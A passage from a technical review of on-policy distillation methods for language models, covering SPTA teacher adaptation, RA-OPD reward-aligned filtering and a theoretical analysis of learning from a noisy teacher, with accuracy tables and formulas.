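SPTA retrains the teacher before ordinary on-policy distillation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues collect responses from the student, cut each at a random point between 1% and 90% of its length, and let the teacher continue. The teacher can correct the student's reasoning or abandon it, and reinforcement learning rewards the teacher when its final answer is correct. The teacher's weights then stay fixed during distillation.

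The next table includes a control in which the teacher received the same amount of reinforcement learning but always started from the question alone:

| Student's average accuracy | Qwen3-4B teacher | DeepSeek 7B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 12.49% | 29.58% |
| Original teacher | 31.52% | 30.20% |
| Teacher with ordinary reinforcement learning | 31.97% | 32.36% |
| Teacher adapted to student prefixes | 35.30% | 33.23% |

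Practice on student-written prefixes explains most of the gain with Qwen3-4B, but less than a third with DeepSeek. With Qwen3-4B, the adapted teacher taught its student better even though the teacher itself was 6.6 points less accurate. A second round with fresh prefixes raised that student's accuracy to 36.57%.

In a third pair, whose teacher had already been trained from the student's starting model with reinforcement learning, SPTA added only 0.82 points. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues caution that this gain could be chance, because they did not repeat the runs with different random seeds. Rewarding final answers also doesn't guarantee better targets for each token, although the students' results suggest that the targets improved.

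### Discarding attempts that conflict with the reward

Gan and colleagues average the teacher's signal over a whole response:

$$G=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t s_t$$

Their method, RA-OPD, keeps a correct response only if $G\ge 0$ and an incorrect one only if $G\le 0$, since the teacher should encourage right answers and discourage wrong ones. Besides the gain shown earlier, RA-OPD raised a 4B student's average score on three programming benchmarks from 55.04% to 58.97%.

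In the main experiment with an 8B student, RA-OPD discarded 48.6% of responses. This figure does not measure how often the teacher was wrong, because the signal is negative on average by construction. $G$ was below zero for 94% of responses, so at least 43% of all responses must have been correct but had a negative $G$. For many of these, the teacher may have assigned a higher probability to a different way of writing the same solution.

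An ablation supports this reading. Training only on the kinds of response that RA-OPD discards raised average accuracy from 26.30% to 43.41%, close to the 44.34% reached by training on all responses. The targets on the discarded kinds were evidently useful on the whole.

The percentages also imply that nearly nine in ten of the responses RA-OPD kept for training were wrong, whereas OG-OPSD trains mostly on correct ones. Both methods improved their students, but in different settings, so it is hard to infer from either gain where a teacher's targets are most often wrong.

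### Learning from a noisy teacher

On-policy distillation can have an advantage even when the teacher makes random mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, analyze a teacher that follows an ideal policy $\pi^*$ except for occasional noise:

$$\pi_\eta=(1-\eta)\,\pi^*+\eta\,\nu$$

At each step, the teacher samples from the noise distribution $\nu$ with probability $\eta$. If $\eta$ is 1%, only 0.7% of 500-token texts are free of noise, and almost none of 5,000 tokens are. A student that learns from teacher-written text may therefore see few examples of how to continue an error-free solution near its end. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the prefix, and the teacher's prediction at each position is still 99% ideal.

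One theorem shows that, in the worst case, the number of teacher-written examples the student needs grows exponentially with the response length $H$, as $(1-\eta)^{-H}$. With on-policy distillation and known noise, about $H^2$ rounds are enough, up to factors that do not depend on length. The proof assumes that the noise rate is limited at every prefix, including those with errors. The falling accuracy of real teachers gives reason to doubt that assumption, so the theorem does not show that their targets remain good late in a flawed response.

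One of their experiments, adding 31 numbers modulo 7 step by step, comes closer to that situation. The teacher failed on 20% of tokens before the first error and on every token after it. Neither training on teacher-written text nor standard on-policy distillation taught the student anything. A variant of on-policy distillation in which the student always writes its most likely token, instead of sampling, reached perfect accuracy.

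On grade-school mathematics problems, researchers made a teacher noisy by sampling from it at a temperature of 4, which lowered its accuracy from 59.89% to 0%. The reverse-KL variant still taught the student something, while the other methods failed. Randomly sampling the student's text adds mistakes that the student would avoid with greedy decoding, so using greedy decoding during training may be a simple way to give the teacher cleaner prefixes.
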